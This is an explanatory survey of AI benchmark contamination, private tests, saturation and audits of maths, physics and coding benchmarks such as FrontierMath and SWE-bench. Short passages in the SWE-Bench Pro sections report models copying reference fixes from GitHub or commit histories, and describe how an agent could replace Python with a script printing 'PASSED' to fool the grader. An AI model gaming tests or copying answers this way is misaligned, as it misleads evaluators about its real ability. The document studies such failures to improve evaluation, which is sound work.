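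Reasoning Gym also supplies training data. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the generated mathematics tasks, and its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. Llama 3.2 3B gained only 1.1 points on MATH, which is within the range of chance, and both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K. The only large gain was in a Qwen2.5 model, and MATH-500 scores in that family also rose with random rewards. The training reward included 0.2 for correct formatting, so measuring how much of the 9.7-point gain came from better mathematics would require a run with a format-only reward.

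### Several variants of each question

A score based on one variant per question depends heavily on chance, and templates make it easy to test many variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by how much scores varied across their 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But if the model had a 79.1% chance of solving each question, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be √(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) = 4.1 points. The measured standard deviation was 3.0 points, so the variation is no greater than one should expect from a model that sometimes makes slips.

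Consistency across variants of the same question mostly reflects accuracy, although it seems to measure understanding more directly. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each variant, independently of the others, it solves all five variants of a question 59% of the time. With a 98% chance, it solves all five 90% of the time. *FormInv* (2026) shows that this effect dominates any raw consistency score. On GSM-Plus, for example, GPT-4 solved both the original and the variant in 81.5% of pairs. Multiplying its two accuracies gives 79.8%, so the paired score adds little information. It is fairer to compare models of equal accuracy, or to compare results on five variants with results from five attempts at the same question.

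Random variants can also miss rare failures. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searches each template for the variants that are hardest for a model. The search changes one detail at a time and keeps the versions that produce hidden states furthest from those on variants the model solved. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell by 2.2% on random GSM-Symbolic variants and by 9.0% on those from the search. Llama 3.1 70B was the steadiest of the models, with a fall of 2.3% on the variants from the search. The method helps show whether a model can fail on a type of problem, but it is a poor measure of memorisation, because any imperfect model fails on some variants and the search looks for those.

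### Training on the generator

A templated question is new to a model only if the model hasn't trained on the template. If the baker's morning sales range from 5 to 40 loaves and the multiplier from 2 to 5, there are 36 × 4 = 144 possible questions. A test of 50 random draws would contain eight or nine pairs of identical questions on average, and a training set of 10,000 draws would almost certainly include every question. Stojanovski and colleagues' claim that their generators rule out memorisation because no two problems are identical holds only for tasks with a very large number of possible problems.

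Public generators are now common in training. *TRON* (2026) lists Reasoning Gym and three similar collections as sources of reinforcement-learning tasks and adds 520 of its own for visual reasoning. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses Reasoning Gym's version of GSM-Symbolic as one of its tasks. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) describes TemplateGSM, which has 7,473 templates written by GPT-4 and about 1,000 problems from each. A fixed sample from a generator can leak like any other test, as half of ZebraLogic's program-generated puzzles did.

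Training on variants can raise a score considerably. Mondorf and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Symbolic variants it had answered incorrectly, and its accuracy on other variants rose from 69.3% to 83.0% when they used the hardest third. The sizes of their training and test sets imply that both drew on the same 100 templates, so the model may have learned those templates rather than a broader skill. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause and tested it on questions from different templates. After training, it did slightly better on questions with one extra clause and worse on those with two.

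If a model's score does not drop on altered problems, that is weak evidence that it did not train on the test, because a model that trained on the original questions and many variants of them will do equally well on both. Keeping some templates private helps, and so does testing at difficulty levels above those used in training. Newly written replicas of a test avoid templates, but people have to write them.

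Generators also cover a narrow range of skills. They work only for problems whose answers a program can compute or check. Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes much work that depends on wide knowledge, creativity or unstructured answers. Their tasks are limited to text and a single response. A model could do well on all 100 of them and still be poor at finding a fault in a large program or judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

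## Testing on new and unpublished problems

Altered problems share a method or a template with questions that the model may have trained on. A tester can avoid this overlap by using unpublished questions or questions written after the model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends. Anyone can check when a published question appeared, but it stays new only until the next models train on it. A private question can stay useful for longer, though outsiders have to trust the people who hold it.

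GSM1k was an early benchmark whose problems were both new and unpublished. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data-labelling company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 word problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They matched the two sets on the number of steps and on how often people solved the problems, and kept the new questions private. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and models more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

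### Contests as a supply of new questions

MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, began by testing models on each year's mathematics competitions. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) covers 162 problems from seven sources, including AIME, several university-run tournaments and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team left out easier contests, such as Kangaroo, that models had already mastered. They usually ran the models between a few hours and a few days after a contest and gave them four attempts at each problem. The leaderboard puts a warning on the scores of models released after the contest.

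On a test of 30 problems, even rare grading errors matter. MathArena therefore graded final answers separately with a rule-based parser and a Gemini model, and a person checked any response where the two grades differed. For proofs, two experts independently marked anonymised solutions. GPT-5 had the highest average score on four final-answer contests, 91.3%, but earned only 38% of the points on the Olympiad's proofs.

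*LiveCodeBench* (2024) does the same for programming. It collects problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder, records each problem's publication date, and grades solutions by running them on tests. A tester can then select only the problems published after a given model's training cut-off.

### Telling difficulty from leakage

Balunovic and colleagues compared the models with human contestants to allow for differences in difficulty between years. Suppose a contestant who beat 90% of the field scored 60% on AIME in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A model that scores 50% on the 2025 test should score about 60% on the 2024 one. If it scores 75%, the extra 15 points suggest that it had already seen the older questions.

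Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicts. QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher, equivalent to 12 of the 30 problems. On HMMT, a less prominent contest run by Harvard and MIT students, the gaps were much smaller.

The number of models above the line is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same 30 questions. If the 2024 questions happened to suit language models better than people, every model would have scored too high. The smaller gaps on HMMT make it less likely that a general difference between people and models explains the results, but they don't rule out a peculiarity of one year's AIME. QwQ-32B-Preview's result is more convincing because it stands far above the other models' results on the same questions.

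Older models can also help separate the effect of harder problems from that of a leak. Suppose a model whose cut-off precedes both tests scores 40% on the first and 34% on the second, while a newer model that could have trained on the first test falls from 70% to 55%. If the change in difficulty affects both models equally, it explains 6 of the newer model's 15 points and leaves 9 that could come from a leak. With a rolling test, the timing of the drops also helps. Harder problems should lower every model's score from the same month onwards, whereas leaked problems should produce a drop near each model's own cut-off. LiveCodeBench reports that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, which was shortly before the models came out.

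A third way to account for difficulty is to group contest problems by difficulty rating. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this in *Math competitions*. It reports that public models of the GPT-5 generation solved more than 95% of problems rated up to 5, so a large drop on new problems with those ratings would need an explanation other than difficulty.

A new contest can also contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem. They say these were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results, which is plausible for models that solve nearly everything. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only five AIME 2025 problems in Wu and colleagues' audit, so the eight with similar versions online could account for its whole score. AIME 2025 is therefore a weaker control for the Qwen experiments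 than its date suggests.

### From contests to research papers

Most of the contests are now too easy for the best models. According to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 100% on AIME 2026 by June. MathArena had assembled Apex, which *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as 12 problems from 2025 contests that the best models of the time could not solve. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.25% on Apex, but the problems were no longer new by then, so exposure to them could account for some of that score.

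*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena replaced contests with questions from recent research papers. MathArena releases a new edition of its ArXivMath test almost every month and retires each one after three months. A language model screens the abstracts of new papers and rejects about 95% of them. For the rest, it reads the full paper and extracts one question with a single definite answer. It then checks that the question is self-contained, that earlier work doesn't answer it and that its wording doesn't give the answer away. A person then reviews the question. Each edition takes about $100 in model calls and one day of a reviewer's time.

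In August 2026, the team began to favour questions that had been open until the source paper answered them, and 25 of that month's 57 questions were of this kind. The team's rule-based parser had trouble with more complicated answers, so the team replaced it with a model judge that gave the correct verdict on 99.65% of earlier responses.

GPT-6.1 Sol leads MathArena's three current research tests with an estimated average of 80.6%, while GPT-5, the best model a year earlier, scored just under 20%. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always do about equally well on editions from before and after their release, which is evidence against a large leak. A single edition's score has a 95% interval of about ±10 points, given 57 questions and an accuracy of 80%, so only the pattern over many models and editions is informative. In one of the three tests, BrokenArXiv, models should refuse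 to prove false claims. GPT-6.1 Sol helped prepare its September and October editions and might favour claims that it interprets correctly, although a person checks them all.

### How developers of private tests write and guard them

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), recounts its history. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the first version, whose three tiers range from hard undergraduate problems to early doctoral ones. For Tier 4, added in 2025, professors and postdoctoral researchers typically spent weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one problem with a checkable answer.

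According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, experts vet the problems, and 12 of the current 338 are public. A model can run Python and use up to a million tokens per problem. It submits a short program that returns the answer, so no one has to grade a proof.

Humanity's Last Exam covers many academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for questions, accepted only questions that leading models had failed to answer correctly, and had experts review them. The 2,500 main questions are public, although Balunovic and colleagues call the exam private. The organisers hold back a further set to check for overfitting.

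OpenAI's GDPval (2025) measures performance on professional work with 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering plan, from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and other experts reviewed them. Graders compare a model's product with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and kept the rest private, which keeps them out of other developers' training data. Keeping them out of OpenAI's own training data depends on the company separating its test and training teams.

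Testing a model through its developer's service can also leak a private test, because the developer receives the questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security, after confirming on public benchmarks that the model did equally well there. This precaution works only for models with public weights.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

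OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI could see all the problem statements and solutions, except the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch can test any model on the problems, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

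Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's consent to do so. Epoch named OpenAI as the funder around the time of the o3 announcement, but didn't explain OpenAI's access to the problems until later. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote that "we should have pushed harder" for transparency. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. One commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* suggested that OpenAI put this agreement in writing and state exactly how it had used the data.

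A developer that promises not to train on FrontierMath problems can still use its FrontierMath scores to choose between versions of a model. Problem statements are also useful for training without their solutions. Zuo and colleagues, for example, raised a model's scores on AIME 2024 by training it on the test's questions, with the majority vote among the model's own answers in place of the correct answers.

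The holdout sets make it possible to check whether OpenAI's access to problems affected its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI had from the first version's private problem set and gives GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on each part of the set.

| Part of the test | What OpenAI held | Problems | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Statements and solutions | 237 | 52% |
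| Tiers 1–3 | Statements only | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | Statements and solutions | 28 | 25% |
| Tier 4 | Nothing | 20 | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the one on Tier 4 goes against the idea that access helped. On Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval for the difference runs from scores about 5 points higher on the holdout problems to 25 points lower, so a moderate benefit from seeing the solutions is still possible. The two parts may also not be equally hard.

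Epoch AI has since adopted different terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems. On its *FrontierMath* page about these problems, it offers anyone paid access to the programs that check solutions and commits to giving no one exclusive access.

### From 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4

When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Together, models had solved three problems, partly by relying on correct assumptions they had not justified. Fourteen months later, models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, although Epoch had suggested that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

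| Version of Tier 4 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Best model in July 2025 | about 5% |
| Original | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| Revised in June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Revised in June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% |
| Revised in June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. The model also solved the last remaining problem that no earlier model had solved. QbitAI reports that the problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, found the solution close to his own, whereas earlier models had tried numerical shortcuts.

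In the June revision, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. Even if all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly, the best score in July 2025 would have been only about 8% on the other 31. Epoch had also raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. Models that can use a higher limit benefit from it, so some of the rise in scores reflects longer attempts.

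OpenAI's access can't be the main reason for the rise either. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and its developer, Anthropic, has no access to the private problems under the agreement. The remaining way the problems could leak is through the evaluations, which expose the questions but not the answers.

### Saturation of public and private tests

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They took the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, and computed

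R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. They count a benchmark as highly saturated if S is at least 0.7, which was true of 29 of the 60.

The standard error uses √n instead of the number of questions, n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis. On MATH-500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. Treating the 500 questions as about 22 gives a standard error of 3.4 points and very high saturation (S = 0.92), while the usual formula gives 0.7 points and low saturation (S = 0.14). Akhtar and colleagues report that using n keeps only 18% of the benchmarks in the same saturation category but changes their order little. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

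The study found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and concluded that secrecy doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The study also took only one snapshot of each leaderboard, so it can't show how quickly any benchmark became saturated. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, with 55% of those over five years old above the threshold compared with 43% of those under two, but this trend was not significant by itself. In a joint analysis, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

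New questions didn't prevent the top models from scoring about the same either. LiveBench, which adds questions regularly, had S = 0.99, and LiveCodeBench had S = 0.77. LiveBench's top scores were close together even though they were only around 79%. Humanity's Last Exam still separated the models, with 11.4 points between first and fifth place and S = 0.22.

If leaked questions were the main cause of the general rise in scores, scores on well-guarded private tests should have stayed low, but those on FrontierMath did not. Much of the rise must therefore come from something that also works on unseen problems, such as greater ability, practice on similar problems or larger computing budgets. Contamination could still have raised scores on public tests earlier, or lifted one model above another, even if public and private tests both end up near their ceilings. Saturation does no harm if models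 have mastered the task, though a customer choosing between two models that score 98% and 99% needs a different test.

### Looking up answers during a test

MathArena takes its questions from public papers, so it is at risk of the search-time contamination that Wang and colleagues found on medical benchmarks. It now tests models in an isolated environment with Python and the mathematics software SageMath but no internet connection. This prevents the models from finding the source paper, but it also leaves out literature search, which is part of real research.

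Epoch AI allows web search in some FrontierMath runs because, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the problems are not public and consulting papers is legitimate. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT Agent, the only model with web search, solved 14 problems that no other model did. Epoch thinks search explains this, since some of the problems call for adapting published results.

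GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that contained much of the work the problem was meant to require. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Finding relevant papers is a useful research skill, but relying on one makes the solution weaker evidence that the model could have produced the mathematics itself.

When a test requires web access, the tester can block sites that host the benchmark and filter out pages that contain its canary string. The agent can still find a copy that lacks the string on a site the tester didn't block. If the tester logs every page the agent opens, they can find such cases afterwards and recompute the score without them. Repeating the test offline shows how much search contributes in total, but not how much of that contribution was legitimate. If the questions are private, the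 agent's search queries can reveal their wording to the search company.

An agent without web access can still find the answer if it is on the machine. A programming task may come with a copy of the project's history that includes the later fix, so the tester has to delete all history after the date of the issue.

### Problems without a known answer

An unsolved problem has no answer to leak. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 of Paul Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, which can check the proof without a reference solution. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68.

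In May 2026, Greg Burnham of Epoch argued that no reasoning test can still be text-only, short, easy to grade, and solvable by human experts but not by AI. He writes in Epoch AI's *AI in math* that designers must give up at least one of these features. The Erdős test lacks the last feature, since experts have not solved its problems either. A low score is therefore hard to interpret, because a model could be better than most mathematicians and still solve none of the problems. Once someone publishes a proof, later models can also learn it or look it up, so that problem is no longer protected against leaks.

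## Auditing test questions and their graders

A private question can still mismeasure a model if its answer key or grader is wrong. Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem. After checking a random sample a second time, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By its June update, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Some of the corrections may have been minor, but the original reviewers clearly missed most of the errors.

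### How an audit works

Expert review is expensive, so auditors usually start with the questions most likely to be faulty. If strong models repeatedly fail a question, it may be hard, or its grader may reject correct answers. Auditors also need to check suspicious successes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the programming tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

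Auditors can also compare how strong and weak models do on each question. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, often gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance of success, and one two units below it has a 12% chance. A wrong answer key can reverse this pattern and make a negative. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses response patterns to choose questions for people to check. One GSM8K question had 150 as its key although the correct answer is 240, because the reference solution in effect had Nancy eat only one apple a day.

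Several reviewers then judge each question independently and classify any fault. The table gives typical examples. The examples of a wrong key and a grader error come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which examined nine benchmarks. The rest come from the programming and physics audits below.

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | The solution treats a percentage loss in value as a fixed amount | Too low |
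| Ambiguous question | The answer depends on a convention that the question doesn't state | Too low |
| Grader error | The grader accepts "4" but rejects "4.00" | Too low |
| Narrow test | The test requires one particular function name | Too low |
| Wide test | The test checks for fixes that the task doesn't request | Too low |
| Low-coverage test | A cache that stores nothing passes | Too high |
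| Leaky instruction | The task description walks through the reference solution | Too high |

Finally, the auditors repair or drop the faulty questions and recompute the score. An audit that examines only failures will overstate the correction. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 questions, and 10 of its passes and 10 of its failures are on faulty questions. Dropping only the faulty questions it failed gives 70/90, or 78%, while dropping all the faulty questions gives 60/80, or 75%.

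### SWE-bench Verified

The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the code changes that originally fixed each issue. Developers wrote them to check one particular fix, so they may reject others that work equally well. OpenAI tried to remove tasks with such tests when it created the benchmark in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks: 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests and 5.1% had other faults.

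One narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request to show type hints in its diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which is in the original fix but not in the issue. A model can solve the problem without writing a function of that name, but the tests then fail at the import, before they check the solution.

One example of a wide test comes from the algebra library SymPy. The original code change fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

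The 59.4% corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time, 80.9%. But models could pass some of the worst tasks, probably with help from memorised fixes. The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

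The audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, so it could easily have missed tests that accept incomplete fixes.

#### An independent check

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked all 500 tasks for tests that are too strict. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and hidden tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. In one flagged task, a date selector in the web framework Django crashes when someone enters a huge year. The description doesn't specify what the selector should return instead, but the test accepts only the text "0-0-0".

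A task counted as overspecified only if both models flagged it. On 206 tasks already classified from other evidence, the pair flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23.4%. Applying the formula that corrects a reward for verifier errors gives an estimated share of (0.234 − 0.043) / 0.850 = 22.5%. The correction is small, but it relies on error rates from clear cases, and the pair may do worse on borderline ones.

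Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for flagged tasks, and reran 2,186 failed solutions from the top 30 entries on the leaderboard. Of these, 61% now passed. Loosening any test can let more solutions through, so they also made the model loosen tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of failed solutions passed, and most of the passing solutions came from five tasks. The difference supports the flags, although Claude was one of the two judges and also loosened the tests.

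If all the newly passing solutions counted, each of the top 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. These gains are upper bounds because a loosened test can accept a wrong solution. For one task, the new test accepted any absolute file path that mentioned Pylint, including nonsensical ones.

Tests that are too lenient may matter even more. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests and rejected about 20% of the previously passing solutions from the top 30 entries. At that rate, an entry with 400 passes would lose about 80, compared with a median gain of 45 from the loosened tests. The stricter tests may also reject some correct solutions, as tests written by models often do, so it is unclear whether the original scores were too high or too low overall.

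### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 longer tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one in its original codebase, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each of the 286 tasks, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so these figures exclude any faults that the filter missed.

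#### Passing a broken task

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have come from broken tasks. With the engineers' figure of 249 broken tasks, the minimum is 105.

Low-coverage tests can explain some of these passes, because an incomplete solution can satisfy them. The pipeline flagged low coverage as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and the engineers did so in 9.4% (about 69). Even if the model passed all of these tasks, at least 26 of its passes by the pipeline's count, or 36 by the engineers', came from tasks with other faults, such as strict tests or misleading instructions. A model can still pass such a task by guessing the missing detail, inferring it from the surrounding code, recalling a memorised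 fix or finding the fix during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

#### The makers' repairs

Scale AI, which made the benchmark, published a revised version with the AI company Reflection AI in October 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, or 480 in total (66%). For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific changes were to grading files, often just to stop the grader from running unrelated tests. Excluding grading faults, environment faults and 21 miscellaneous cases leaves 212 tasks, or 29%. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two audits used different categories and may not have flagged the same tasks.

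Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flagged tasks. The instructions had to state any behaviour the hidden tests checked, without revealing how the reference solution worked. The engineers discarded a task if the fault was in its tests. To check new instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a fix using only those instructions. The team kept the new instructions only if this fix passed the hidden tests.

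One repaired task concerned a program that lists applications on a Mac. The test checked for the name "Sample", but the instructions didn't mention removing the ".app" ending, and no model had passed. Once the instructions included this detail, all five systems the team compared solved it.

The team also changed the grader so that it applies the agent's code changes to a fresh copy of the project before running the tests. The original grader ran in the environment the agent had just used, so an agent could replace Python with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full credit. During the task, the agent can connect only to its own model.

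On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest model tested, 87.2%. The near-perfect scores show that the tasks can be solved. However, the team had used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to look for faults, so it was less likely to find problems that affected only other models. This may give Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 an advantage. The projects' fixes were also public before the models were released, and repairing a task doesn't remove its solution from a model's training data.

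OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch. This should reduce the mismatch between old issues and their tests, but it doesn't remove ambiguity. *TestJack* (2026) found that in 29 of 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a newly written benchmark, the reference solution did something that the instructions didn't mention and most successful attempts didn't do.

### Answer keys in physics

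Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists at Yale and elsewhere review questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). They attributed 194 of 308 errors to the question or its answer key, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model.

On one question about a rope around three balls, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of each ball. The answer key had √6P/18, which is equal, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit. Another question asked for the energy of a quantum system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, although the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four.

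The clearest evidence comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the theory of solids and other condensed matter. Physicists reviewed every question, repaired 29 and dropped one. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. Deciding which assumptions to add took some judgement, but 49 of the 50 questions remained in the test.

The rise on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, from 47.3% to 78.7%, is harder to interpret. The model earned the equivalent of about 96 correct answers on the original 202 questions and 91 on the 116 that remained, so the percentage rose only because 86 faulty questions were dropped. The physicists had reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt in an earlier run. Any faulty question it passed at least once stayed in the test, so 78.7% may be too high. The original score was still a poor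 measure of the model's physics, since at least 43% of the questions were faulty.

### Construct validity

Even if every question and grader is sound, a score may not support the claim people base on it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a high score on GSM8K is good evidence that a model can solve school word problems, but much weaker evidence that it can reason logically in general.

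Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out many benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper gives no evidence of validity, but users then have little reason to rely on a broad claim.

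One of the eight recommendations from Bean and colleagues is to separate the ability being tested from other skills the test requires. GSM8K is meant to test reasoning, but a model also has to do the arithmetic correctly. They suggest having the model submit a mathematical expression for the grader to calculate. They also recommend choosing questions that represent the whole range of the task. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model that does well on it may still struggle with larger numbers.

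Another way to check a test is to compare its scores with those on other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard criteria. A test of mathematical reasoning has convergent validity if models that do well on it also tend to do well on other tests of mathematical reasoning. It has discriminant validity if its scores are less closely related to scores on tests of different abilities. Contamination can distort this comparison, because a model trained on several public mathematics tests may do well on all of them without being better at mathematics.

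### Audit trails

Faults like these are often invisible to someone who sees only a leaderboard. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail, which would report:

- how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed;
- any details that the tests require but the instructions omit;
- the steps taken to prevent leaks;
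- the uncertainty that remains;
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE but did not disclose what the test contained or how the company had checked it.

OpenAI's two audits of public benchmarks would not fully meet this standard either, because the company did not publish its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, outsiders can't rescore older models on the tasks OpenAI judged sound or find out where other auditors disagree with it. Aggarwal and Hu did publish their data.

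A detailed audit trail can leak answers. If it states that the Django test expects "0-0-0", later models may learn this from their training data, while older ones still have to guess. Adding the missing requirement to the task's instructions, as Dan and colleagues did, gives every model the same information. For a private benchmark, the owner can publish the number of faults of each type and the score with and without the faulty questions, but outsiders would still have to trust the owner's judgment about which questions are faulty.
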